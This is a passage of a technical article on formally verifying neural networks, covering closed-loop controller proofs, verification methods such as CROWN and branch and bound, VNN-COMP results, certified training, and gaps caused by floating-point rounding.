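Here x is the state, such as positions and speeds, u(x) is the network's command in that state, and f gives the resulting rate of change. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each command changes the state that determines the next command. A closed-loop proof starts with a set of possible starting states. The verification tool computes limits on the commands the network can give in that set, then uses them to compute a region containing every state the plant can reach before the next command. It repeats the calculation from that region for each later command. If no region overlaps the unsafe states, the system cannot become unsafe within the period examined.

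Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the yearly friendly competition for such proofs, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another at about 30 metres per second when the one in front suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance that the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. The results for six of the benchmarks show the range of difficulty:

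| Benchmark | What must hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Safe gap for 5 seconds | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Reaches its target height and stays there, within 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, one in 33 seconds and one in 58 minutes |
| Double pendulum | Angles and speeds stay within limits | Tools proved it for one controller and disproved it for another |
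| Airplane | Stays near its course for 2 seconds | Three tools found violations |
| Pole on a cart | Upright and centred from second 8 to second 10 | One tool proved it, for starting ranges 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | Speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | Open, except for a smaller set of starting speeds |

Together, the tools settled ten of the twelve benchmarks, by proof or by finding a violation, although they settled one of the ten only in a simplified form. The benchmarks and verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can analyse some larger networks in isolation. Verifying a controller in a loop is harder because the region computed at each step is slightly too large, and the next step starts from that region. The cart's controller acts every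 0.02 seconds, so a proof about ten seconds has to cover 500 steps. For the docking spacecraft, simulated flights look stable, but the computed region grows until it is useless.

The proofs also depend on assumptions about the system being controlled. The VerticalCAS benchmark is a relative of ACAS X that gives only vertical advice. Its specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools simplified this to a pilot who always picks the middle option or one who always picks the worst. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are provably safe with the first pilot and unsafe with the second. The timing of commands matters too. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range, assuming a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool assumed that commands change continuously and found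 that the pendulum misses the range.

### Where the camera breaks the argument

All twelve of these controllers receive the state as at most 12 numbers. A controller that steers by camera receives an image instead, so the closed-loop proof also needs a function R that turns each state into the image the camera would record. For a real street, R would have to cover weather, dirt on the lens, the clothes of passers-by and much else. *Action-Guided Reachability* lists the lack of an analytical model from states to images for complex scenes as the first challenge for vision-based systems.

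*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a second network to produce an image from a state, and uses that network in place of the camera during the proof.

The VNN-COMP benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera uses the same device. A trained image generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof covers every image that the generator can produce from those four numbers. If the camera records something that the generator never produces, such as a puddle, the proof doesn't apply. To close that gap, somebody would have to specify what a faithful image of a taxiway is, which is as hard as specifying a pedestrian.

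For simple scenes, R can be written down. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a picture into its objects, computes limits on how each pixel can change as the objects move, and combines them with a closed-loop analysis. The demonstrations use a pole on a cart and two kinds of pendulum from a standard set of simulated tasks, where a short program draws every picture.

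Without R, we can't derive an exact requirement for the network from the requirement on the system, as we could for the car in the cross-wind. Seshia and colleagues can still use the braking rule to work out which situations matter most, since missing an obstacle may be harmless when it is far away but not when it is close. However, they describe the result as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

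### Why "do no harm" has no formal version

General-purpose language models lack even these partial remedies. To prove that a model does no harm, a developer needs a set of inputs and a test for outputs. The set of all texts up to a certain length is easy to define, but whether an answer does harm depends on facts outside the text. A nurse and a poisoner can type the same question about a lethal dose. No formula identifies the requests that the model should refuse or the answers that are harmful. The developer could use a second model to judge the answers, but the judge would also be a trained network without a specification, and a proof that the two models agree would not rule out harmful answers that the judge mistakenly accepts.

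Local robustness also transfers badly to language. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a slight change to every pixel, but adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and the answer should then change too. Verifiers work with sentences that another program has already turned into lists of numbers, and they prove properties of regions around those lists. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that if such an encoding uses 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the range between them also contains meaningless values such as 0.97. VNN-COMP's sentence-classification benchmark has the most questions of any in the competition, 1,080, but its network has only 30 inputs and about 4,000 weights.

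Specifying the whole system doesn't help either, because it includes everyone who talks to the model and, if the model can act on its own, every program and website it uses. Nobody has an equation for how these respond. Developers can state narrower requirements exactly, for example that every reply follows a given file format or that no payment exceeds a set limit, and ordinary software can check each output against them. But a model could meet all such requirements and still give dangerous advice.

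## How is a property of a network proved, and for how large a network?

Once somebody has written a property down, a verifier has to settle a statement of the form

for all x in X: f(x) ∈ S

Here X is the set of inputs the property covers, f is the function the network computes, and S is the set of acceptable outputs. For an ACAS Xu network, X might contain every encounter with a distant, slow intruder, and S might contain every output with a "clear of conflict" score below 1,500.

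A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the proof methods work:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. Up to x = 0.5, the second neuron outputs zero and y equals x. Beyond that point both neurons rise together and y stays at 0.5, so the property is true. A verifier has to prove this by a method that also works for thousands of neurons.

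### Why no method is fast on every network

ReLU makes each hidden neuron act as a switch that is on when the neuron's weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed pattern of switches, the network reduces to a single weighted sum. Linear programming, a technique for maximising such a sum under linear limits, can then check whether the property holds for that pattern. But even an ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Many of these never occur, but the verifier has to prove that too.

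In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network violates such a property is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and a fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

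Verification is hard because a small network can encode a logic puzzle. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a set of such networks for VNN-COMP. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true at once. If the inputs a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 otherwise. A network can have one such neuron per clause and subtract all their outputs from 1, so that its output reaches 1 only when every clause is true. Two more neurons per variable can exclude inputs that are neither true nor false, since ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between. A method that verified all such networks quickly would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

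The theorem is about the worst case. Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all networks. But the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train, and even the puzzles are often manageable. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 of them in 2026, with a limit of about 100 seconds each, although the largest have 100 variables and so 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. A verifier can also give up completeness and return "unknown" when a quick calculation fails.

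### Limits instead of cases

Most verifiers use bound propagation, a quick layer-by-layer calculation of limits that the outputs cannot exceed for any input in X.

Its simplest version, interval arithmetic, records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. In the example, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 1. The second receives x − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and so outputs between 0 and 0.5. The difference y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This limit is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6, because it combines the first neuron's output at x = 1 with the second neuron's output at x = 0.5 or below, although both outputs always depend on the same x.

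CROWN, a method from 2018, preserves the connection by replacing each uncertain neuron with straight lines. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below the line a(x − 0.5). Substituting the line for the second neuron gives

y ≤ x − a(x − 0.5) = (1 − a)x + 0.5a

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5a. A slope of 0 gives 1, which is the interval limit again. A slope of 0.5 gives 0.75, which is still too loose. A slope of 1 gives 0.5, which proves the property and is also the true maximum.

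CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, improves them by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. In the example, each increase of 0.1 in the slope lowers the limit by 0.05, so the steps raise the slope to 1. Every slope in the permitted range gives a correct limit, though a bad choice can make the limit too loose to be useful.

Other tools propagate zonotopes, including CORA from the Technical University of Munich and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as all points that can be reached from a centre by moving along several fixed directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. In the example, x is 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is between −1 and 1. A common approximation of the second neuron is 0.125 + 0.25ε + 0.125η, where η is also between −1 and 1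 and covers the approximation error. Subtracting this from x gives y = 0.375 + 0.25ε − 0.125η, which is at most 0.75, the same bound as with a line of slope 0.5.

In a deep network, CROWN works backward from the output to the input, replacing each neuron's function with straight lines that bound it. It then uses the worst allowed input to calculate a limit on the output. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do fast. But each replacement leaves a gap between the line and the true function, and these gaps can add up from layer to layer until the limit is too loose to prove the property.

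### Splitting the problem

When a limit is too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. If some case is still undecided, it splits that case again. This is branch and bound. The example needs one split, at the point where the second neuron switches on:

- If x ≤ 0.5, the second neuron is off, and y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x ≥ 0.5, the second neuron is on, and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

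A verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of a neuron. Splitting inputs is simpler, and with small enough pieces even interval arithmetic succeeds. On a piece of the range above 0.5, the interval limit is 0.5 plus the width of the piece. Five pieces of width 0.1 are therefore enough for the upper half, and one is enough for the lower half, making six in total. Cutting two inputs as finely would take 36 pieces, and for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph the number of pieces would have more than 2,000 digits. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu networks, which have five, while tools for image networks mostly split on neurons.

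A split on a neuron adds a condition that the bound calculation has to use. In the first case above, the formula y = x by itself gives a limit of 1 on the original range. The condition x ≤ 0.5 means that 0.5 − x is not negative, so adding any positive multiple β of it can only raise the right-hand side:

y ≤ x + β(0.5 − x)

With β = 1, the limit is 0.5. In the example, the verifier could have shortened the input range instead, but in a deep network the condition applies to a hidden neuron and may correspond to a complicated region of inputs. β-CROWN includes such conditions in the bound calculation and optimises their multipliers along with the slopes. The tool α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines these methods and is named after the slopes (α) and the multipliers (β).

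Only neurons that are on for some inputs in X and off for others need splitting. If X is a small region around one photograph, many neurons may keep the same state across X, and the number of cases is then far below 2 to the power of the number of neurons. In the worst case, branch and bound still has to fix the state of every uncertain neuron. Given unlimited time, it proves or disproves any such property of a ReLU network, if rounding errors are ignored.

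One entry in the 2026 competition shows roughly how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, searches for a counterexample by gradient steps and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples and only 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN, which uses splitting, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the questions that CROWN alone could answer.

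### Exact solvers and the ACAS Xu networks

Verifiers can also pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program describes each uncertain neuron by linear conditions and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For the second neuron of the example, with output h, the conditions are

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x − 0.5
- h ≤ 0.5δ
- h ≤ x − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting δ = 1 forces it to equal x − 0.5, so the conditions reproduce ReLU exactly. The solver maximises x − h and finds a maximum of 0.5. It also works by branch and bound, first allowing δ to take values between 0 and 1 and then fixing it at 0 or 1. The 0.5 in each of the last two conditions comes from limits on the neuron's input, and tighter limits leave the solver less to search. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN therefore computes these limits by bound propagation and passes them to a mixed-integer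 solver.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. To verify the example, the solver searches for an x between 0 and 1 with y > 0.6. If it assumes that the second neuron is off, arithmetic shows that y cannot exceed 0.5. The solver records that this neuron must be on, tries that case, and finds that y is exactly 0.5. Both cases contradict y > 0.6, so no counterexample exists. In a larger network, a recorded contradiction may involve only three neurons, and the solver can then skip every pattern that contains the same combination. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, works this way and uses bound propagation for the arithmetic.

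Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an early SMT tool for verifying networks. It extended the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex allowed neurons to violate the ReLU relation temporarily, repaired them one at a time, and split a neuron into its two cases only when repairs kept failing. Its main test was a set of ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and some runs did not finish.

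VNN-COMP now includes 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Four properties are checked on all 45 networks, and six more on one network each. In 2026, three tools answered every question, finding 139 properties true and 47 false. PyRAT took between one and three seconds for each of the first 45 questions. Better algorithms explain only part of the gain, since the tools also ran on recent graphics processors. Four tools also answered all 50 of the new monotonicity questions, finding a counterexample each time.

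### What the competitions measure

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that have changed little since. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer earns nothing. For each benchmark, the organisers convert a tool's points into a percentage of the best tool's points. They then add up the percentages, so a benchmark with 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080. All tools run on rented cloud machines of equal cost.

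Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The table shows the share of regular-track questions that selected tools settled, by a proof or a counterexample.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Settled in 2025 (of 2,699) | Place in 2026 | Settled in 2026 (of 3,373) |
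|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 95% | 1 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 3 | 78% | 3 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 90% | 4 | 78% |
| NNV | 5 | 41% | 5 | 59% |
| CORA | 4 | 69% | 6 | 53% |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 9 | 46% |

The two years' results are not directly comparable because seven of the harder extended benchmarks moved into the regular track in 2026. Progress was uneven on the benchmarks that stayed. From 2025 to 2026, the share of questions that α,β-CROWN settled rose from 65% to 80% for two networks that sort photographs into 100 classes, but stayed at about 62% for two small vision transformers.

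Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck combines most of the methods described above, and none of its answers was penalized. So a language model can now produce a competitive verifier from published techniques, although the limits of those techniques remain.

A score of 94% does not mean that verifiers can settle 94% of the properties an engineer might want, because researchers choose the questions to separate good tools from bad ones. They leave out some questions that are too easy, and few people propose a benchmark that no tool can solve. About a third of the questions in the regular track come from the sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks are tiny.

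The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in advance. In 2025, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties of the 100-class networks held. It received full marks on the benchmark, although α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29 of the 200. Under an alternative scoring that allowed for tiny rounding differences, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong. NNV includes one method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed the questions with counterexamples that an attack could find, so other tools had little chance of exposing a false claim, and we can't tell from the score whether ACT found a better method.

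### Training a network so that it can be verified

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. For x between 0 and 1, the network

0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x)

gives exactly the same outputs as the example. But here interval arithmetic is enough. The neuron outputs between 0 and 0.5, so the network does too, and the property y ≤ 0.6 follows without any lines or splits. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University use the same fact in reverse to make harder benchmarks. Their program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that can be either on or off.

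Certified training is meant to produce networks that are easy to verify. Ordinary training penalises the network's error on each example. Certified training also computes limits on the outputs for all inputs within a distance ε of the example, and penalises the largest error those limits allow. This pushes the weights towards values that keep the limits tight and the answer correct. Many methods use interval arithmetic because it is fast enough to repeat at every training step.

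Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition, using a method that combines the interval penalty with other losses. α,β-CROWN then spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures per network, trying to prove that no change of at most ε to the pixel values alters the network's answer. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

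| Pictures and ε | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

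Networks trained for this guarantee are less accurate. Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 83.5% for the standard network at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, a change that is still hard to notice in many pictures, the same architecture gets only 57.2% right. A bank or a carmaker would have to decide whether having proofs for a third of the network's answers is worth several times as many ordinary mistakes.

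The wide network at 2/255 also shows how verification can hold back training. It classifies more pictures correctly than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN proved fewer of its answers robust and left more than twice as many undecided. If all the undecided answers are robust, the wide network is robust on 74.6% of pictures, against at most 72.6% for the standard one. If none are, it is worse than the standard one by almost six points. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 questions remained undecided after about 35 days of computing on those questions alone.

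### From image classifiers to language models

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark, with about 20 minutes allowed for each. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The leading American companies generally do not publish the sizes of their models.

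However, the number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark contains artificial networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and five tools settled every question about them. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights each, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 questions unanswered. This is partly because their benchmark kept only questions that simpler methods could not answer. Transformers are also harder to approximate, because their attention mechanism multiplies signals that both depend on the input, and a loose bound on a product at one step makes later bounds even looser. Language models are transformers too, so these small networks are a better comparison for them than VGG16.

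The VGG16 properties are also local, meaning that each concerns whether small changes to one stored photograph, in some cases to just one pixel, can alter its classification. People would like to know whether a language model's answers follow a rule for every text that users might type. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out how fast that set of texts grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. A verifier with access only to the model's answers would have to try all of them in the worst case, because the answer to any skipped text could break the rule. A verifier that reads the weights can avoid this only if the set of texts has structure it can exploit, such as a fixed grammar.

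*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against the alternative of building into the model a limit on how strongly any small change of input can affect the output. Such limits depend on distances between the lists of numbers that encode texts, whereas the model computes a function of the texts themselves, which are sequences of separate symbols. Multiplying the limits for individual layers also gives a very pessimistic limit for the whole model. Finally, such limits prevent attention from switching sharply between words, which a model must do to follow exact rules.

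Researchers have begun to prove properties of parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 124 million weights. CROWN gave better bounds than interval arithmetic on small models but worse ones on GPT-2, so a method that works on small networks may not work on larger ones of the same type.

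Researchers often explain a layer of a language model through a simpler stand-in network, trained to imitate the layer with signals that people can interpret. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) computed limits on how far such stand-ins can deviate from GPT-2 when words in a sentence are replaced by synonyms. For one early layer, they could typically prove that no signal differs by more than 1. This guarantee is weak because GPT-2's own signals change by about as much under the same replacements. The stand-ins deviate more in later layers. Loose limits are not the only cause, since attacks also found large deviations there. Training the stand-in for one middle layer to be easier to verify cut the proven deviation by about 90%.

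Verifiers don't yet scale to the whole of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff could not derive the signals that all the possible synonyms would produce at a given layer. Instead, they ran altered sentences through the model, recorded the signals at that layer, and proved the property for the region that those signals span. If another choice of synonyms produces a signal outside that region, the proof does not cover it.

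## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

The proof that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.6 is about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a fixed count of binary digits times a power of two and rounds the result of every operation to a number it can store. Single precision, the usual format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision keeps 53.

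For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ correctly gives 1 in double precision but gives 0 in single precision. The next single-precision number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 2²⁴ + 2, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The order of the additions matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

A network may add up thousands of products for a single neuron. The order of addition depends on the software library, the processor and how many inputs the computer handles at once, and it can change between runs on parallel hardware. Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between the verified network and the running one the implementation gap. They note that verifiers read networks in ONNX, an exchange format that does not record the order of operations. The software that runs the network may also merge layers or switch algorithms to save time.

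Rounding can break a property that holds for real numbers. Some networks use the function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), instead of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls when x rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003. So even if a bank had proved for real numbers that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, the network it runs could refuse an applicant because their income rose slightly.

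### Theoretical and practical soundness

Verifiers compute in floating point too, and well-designed ones account for rounding error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its limits contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if its limits contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier need not be practically sound.

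The sum above shows why. Suppose a verifier working in single precision computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. No step needs rounding, so its lower and upper limits are both 1, the true value. But a deployed network that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ returns 0, which is outside those limits. If the verifier had added in the network's order, its limits would have been 0 and 2, which cover both results.

Szász and colleagues prove this in general for interval arithmetic. A verifier's lower limit is safe for every order of addition if the verifier happens to use the order with the lowest floating-point result, and its upper limit is safe if it uses the order with the highest. But if the hardware may add in any order, there are always sums for which a verifier that uses a badly chosen order gets limits that miss a possible result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably find the lowest result,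 and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. CROWN and zonotope methods have the same weakness, because on a plain sum of constants they work much like interval arithmetic.

To test this, they modified a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour changes with the computing environment. The modified networks classified 98.11% of the digits correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. One network failed when a graphics processor received the digits one at a time, but worked when the same processor received them in batches of ten. A practically sound verifier should not prove any of these networks robust. The table shows how eight verifiers did on 100 digits.

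| Verifiers | Behaviour depends on precision | Depends on order, easy case | Depends on order, harder case | Depends on order, hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the harder case to luck, for instance because some tools compute wider limits than others. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, so the verifiers missed only a possible failure with that network. They still count this as a miss, because listing all the orders a complex environment may use is very hard.

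### Networks that nobody built to deceive

Earlier work had found false proofs for networks that nobody had tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested ordinary image classifiers with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They changed a picture's brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove its classification robust, then searched the region the proof covered for a picture that the running network classified differently. They found such pictures for every implementation of the networks they tried.

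Pictures chosen this way lie at the very edge of what the verifier can prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for pictures that nobody has adjusted. The study used a certifier whose developers had formally verified it. The certifier calls an answer robust if

m > L·ε

where m is the winning class's lead over a competing class, L limits how fast that lead can change, and ε is the size of the permitted change to the input. For three image classifiers, Murray found false certificates, but only at values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The usual values for these classifiers are between 0.14 and 0.3. At those values, an attack on every certified test picture found no false certificate. The attack could have missed some, but most pictures pass the check with room to spare, and the rounding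 errors are tiny.

Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors larger. The networks' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and the certifier still approved most pictures, but the attack now refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates. So rounding is probably not a serious problem for a carmaker that trains its own network and runs it in single precision, but a proof about real numbers is not enough if it buys the network from a supplier it does not trust. Lower precision also makes rounding matter more in networks that nobody has tampered with. With 16-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates at values of ε between 0.0004 and 0.009, thousands of times larger than in single precision.

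### Ways to close the gap

Some networks can run without rounding. Single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic stores every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If a network uses only whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to no more than 2²⁴, the result is exact whatever the order of addition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a theorem of this kind to carry proofs about their written networks over to 32-bit arithmetic. Trained networks rarely meet such a condition because their weights are fractional.

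Developers can instead convert a trained network to use integers, usually 8-bit ones, as many already do to save memory and power. The order of addition then makes no difference, as long as no sum overflows. Jia and Rinard recommend this solution, and Szász and colleagues consider the closely related fixed-point arithmetic promising. But the conversion changes the network's outputs, so the proof has to be about the converted network. Cordeiro and colleagues add that integer networks need different methods, such as integer programming, because mainstream verifiers reason about real numbers.

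If the developer fixes the order of additions, a verifier can follow the same order at the same precision, and its interval limits are then practically sound. *TAO* (2025) mentions tools that work out the order existing software uses, and libraries that make results reproducible but are considerably slower and require considerable engineering effort.

A verifier can also include the rounding in its proof. Murray's own certifier requires

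m > L·ε + E

where E limits the effect of rounding on the lead, for every input in the permitted region. The extra term makes fewer answers provable. On handwritten digits, the share of test pictures certified fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46% to 19%, although measuring the actual rounding errors in advance brought it back up to 33%. Network size does not explain the difference, since a network with the same architecture lost only about one percentage point on handwritten characters. CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the permitted change, so rounding takes up more of the available margin. With 16-bit numbers the certifier could prove nothing at all. It also assumes standard rounding at every step, which some accelerators do not follow.

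Few other tools take this step. Kaulen and colleagues include a description of PyRAT as sound for floating-point arithmetic, but Murray cites PyRAT's method as a way to handle rounding in the verifier's own calculation. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV assume real arithmetic throughout. GPUPoly has a mode for 32-bit networks, but in Murray's tests it proved almost nothing on four of five networks.

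General software verifiers already follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic, because they analyse the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known right answers, from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools were right on 11% and wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA accept that a deployed network will differ from the trained one, and check that the difference is small enough. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) derives the allowed difference from the performance limits set by the designer. One of the networks estimates an aircraft's weight. On 4,288 test samples, its largest error is 0.55 and the limit is 1.0, so the deployed version may differ from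 the trained one by up to 0.44. They repeat the calculation for seven other measures of performance, and the strictest allows a difference of 0.008. On an embedded processor, the 32-bit version passed, differing by at most 0.0000007. A standard 16-bit format also passed, with a difference of 0.003, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, failed with 0.02.

The difference a designer must allow for depends on how exactly the network's description specifies the calculation. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. The first gives only the mathematical formulas, the second adds the number formats, the third adds the order of operations, and the fourth adds which hardware unit performs each operation. Only the fourth can guarantee identical bits, and they consider that very hard to achieve. Their margins remove the need for identical bits, but the team measured the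 differences only on test samples, and other inputs could produce larger ones. They suggest proving a limit for all inputs in future work. With such a limit, a proof about the verified network could also apply to the deployed one. For example, if a verifier showed that a score always stays at least 0.01 below its permitted maximum, and the deployed network's score never differed by more than 0.008, the deployed network's score would also stay below the maximum.

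### Who checks the verifier?

A verifier is a complicated program optimised for speed, and it may contain bugs that have nothing to do with the network. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers. The organisers later found the result unsound because of problems in the way Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides a test for such errors. It uses 26 networks trained to have a total of 206 counterexamples that the usual attacks do not find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

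A verifier can pass such a test and still have bugs. It is safer for the verifier to supply a certificate with each answer, meaning evidence that a small independent program can check. A certificate may accompany a single output of a network or, as here, a statement about all its inputs.

If a property is false, a counterexample certifies it, because anyone can run the network on that input. Rounding complicates even this check. Ladner and colleagues explain that VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. Since 2026, the input must meet the specification exactly, and the judges run the network in a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points,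 but tools that claimed a proof lose none.

A true property needs a longer certificate. Marabou builds one from a result called the Farkas lemma: if a set of linear conditions has no solution, some weighted sum of the conditions is an obvious contradiction. For the two-neuron example, the verifier again assumes that y > 0.6 and splits on the second neuron:

- If the second neuron is off, then y = x and x ≤ 0.5. Adding these conditions to y > 0.6 gives 0.6 < 0.5.
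- If it is on, then y = 0.5, and adding y > 0.6 again gives 0.6 < 0.5.

The certificate lists the two cases and the weights used in each sum. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and redo the additions, which requires no search. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes how the tool builds the full certificate as a tree that grows with every split.

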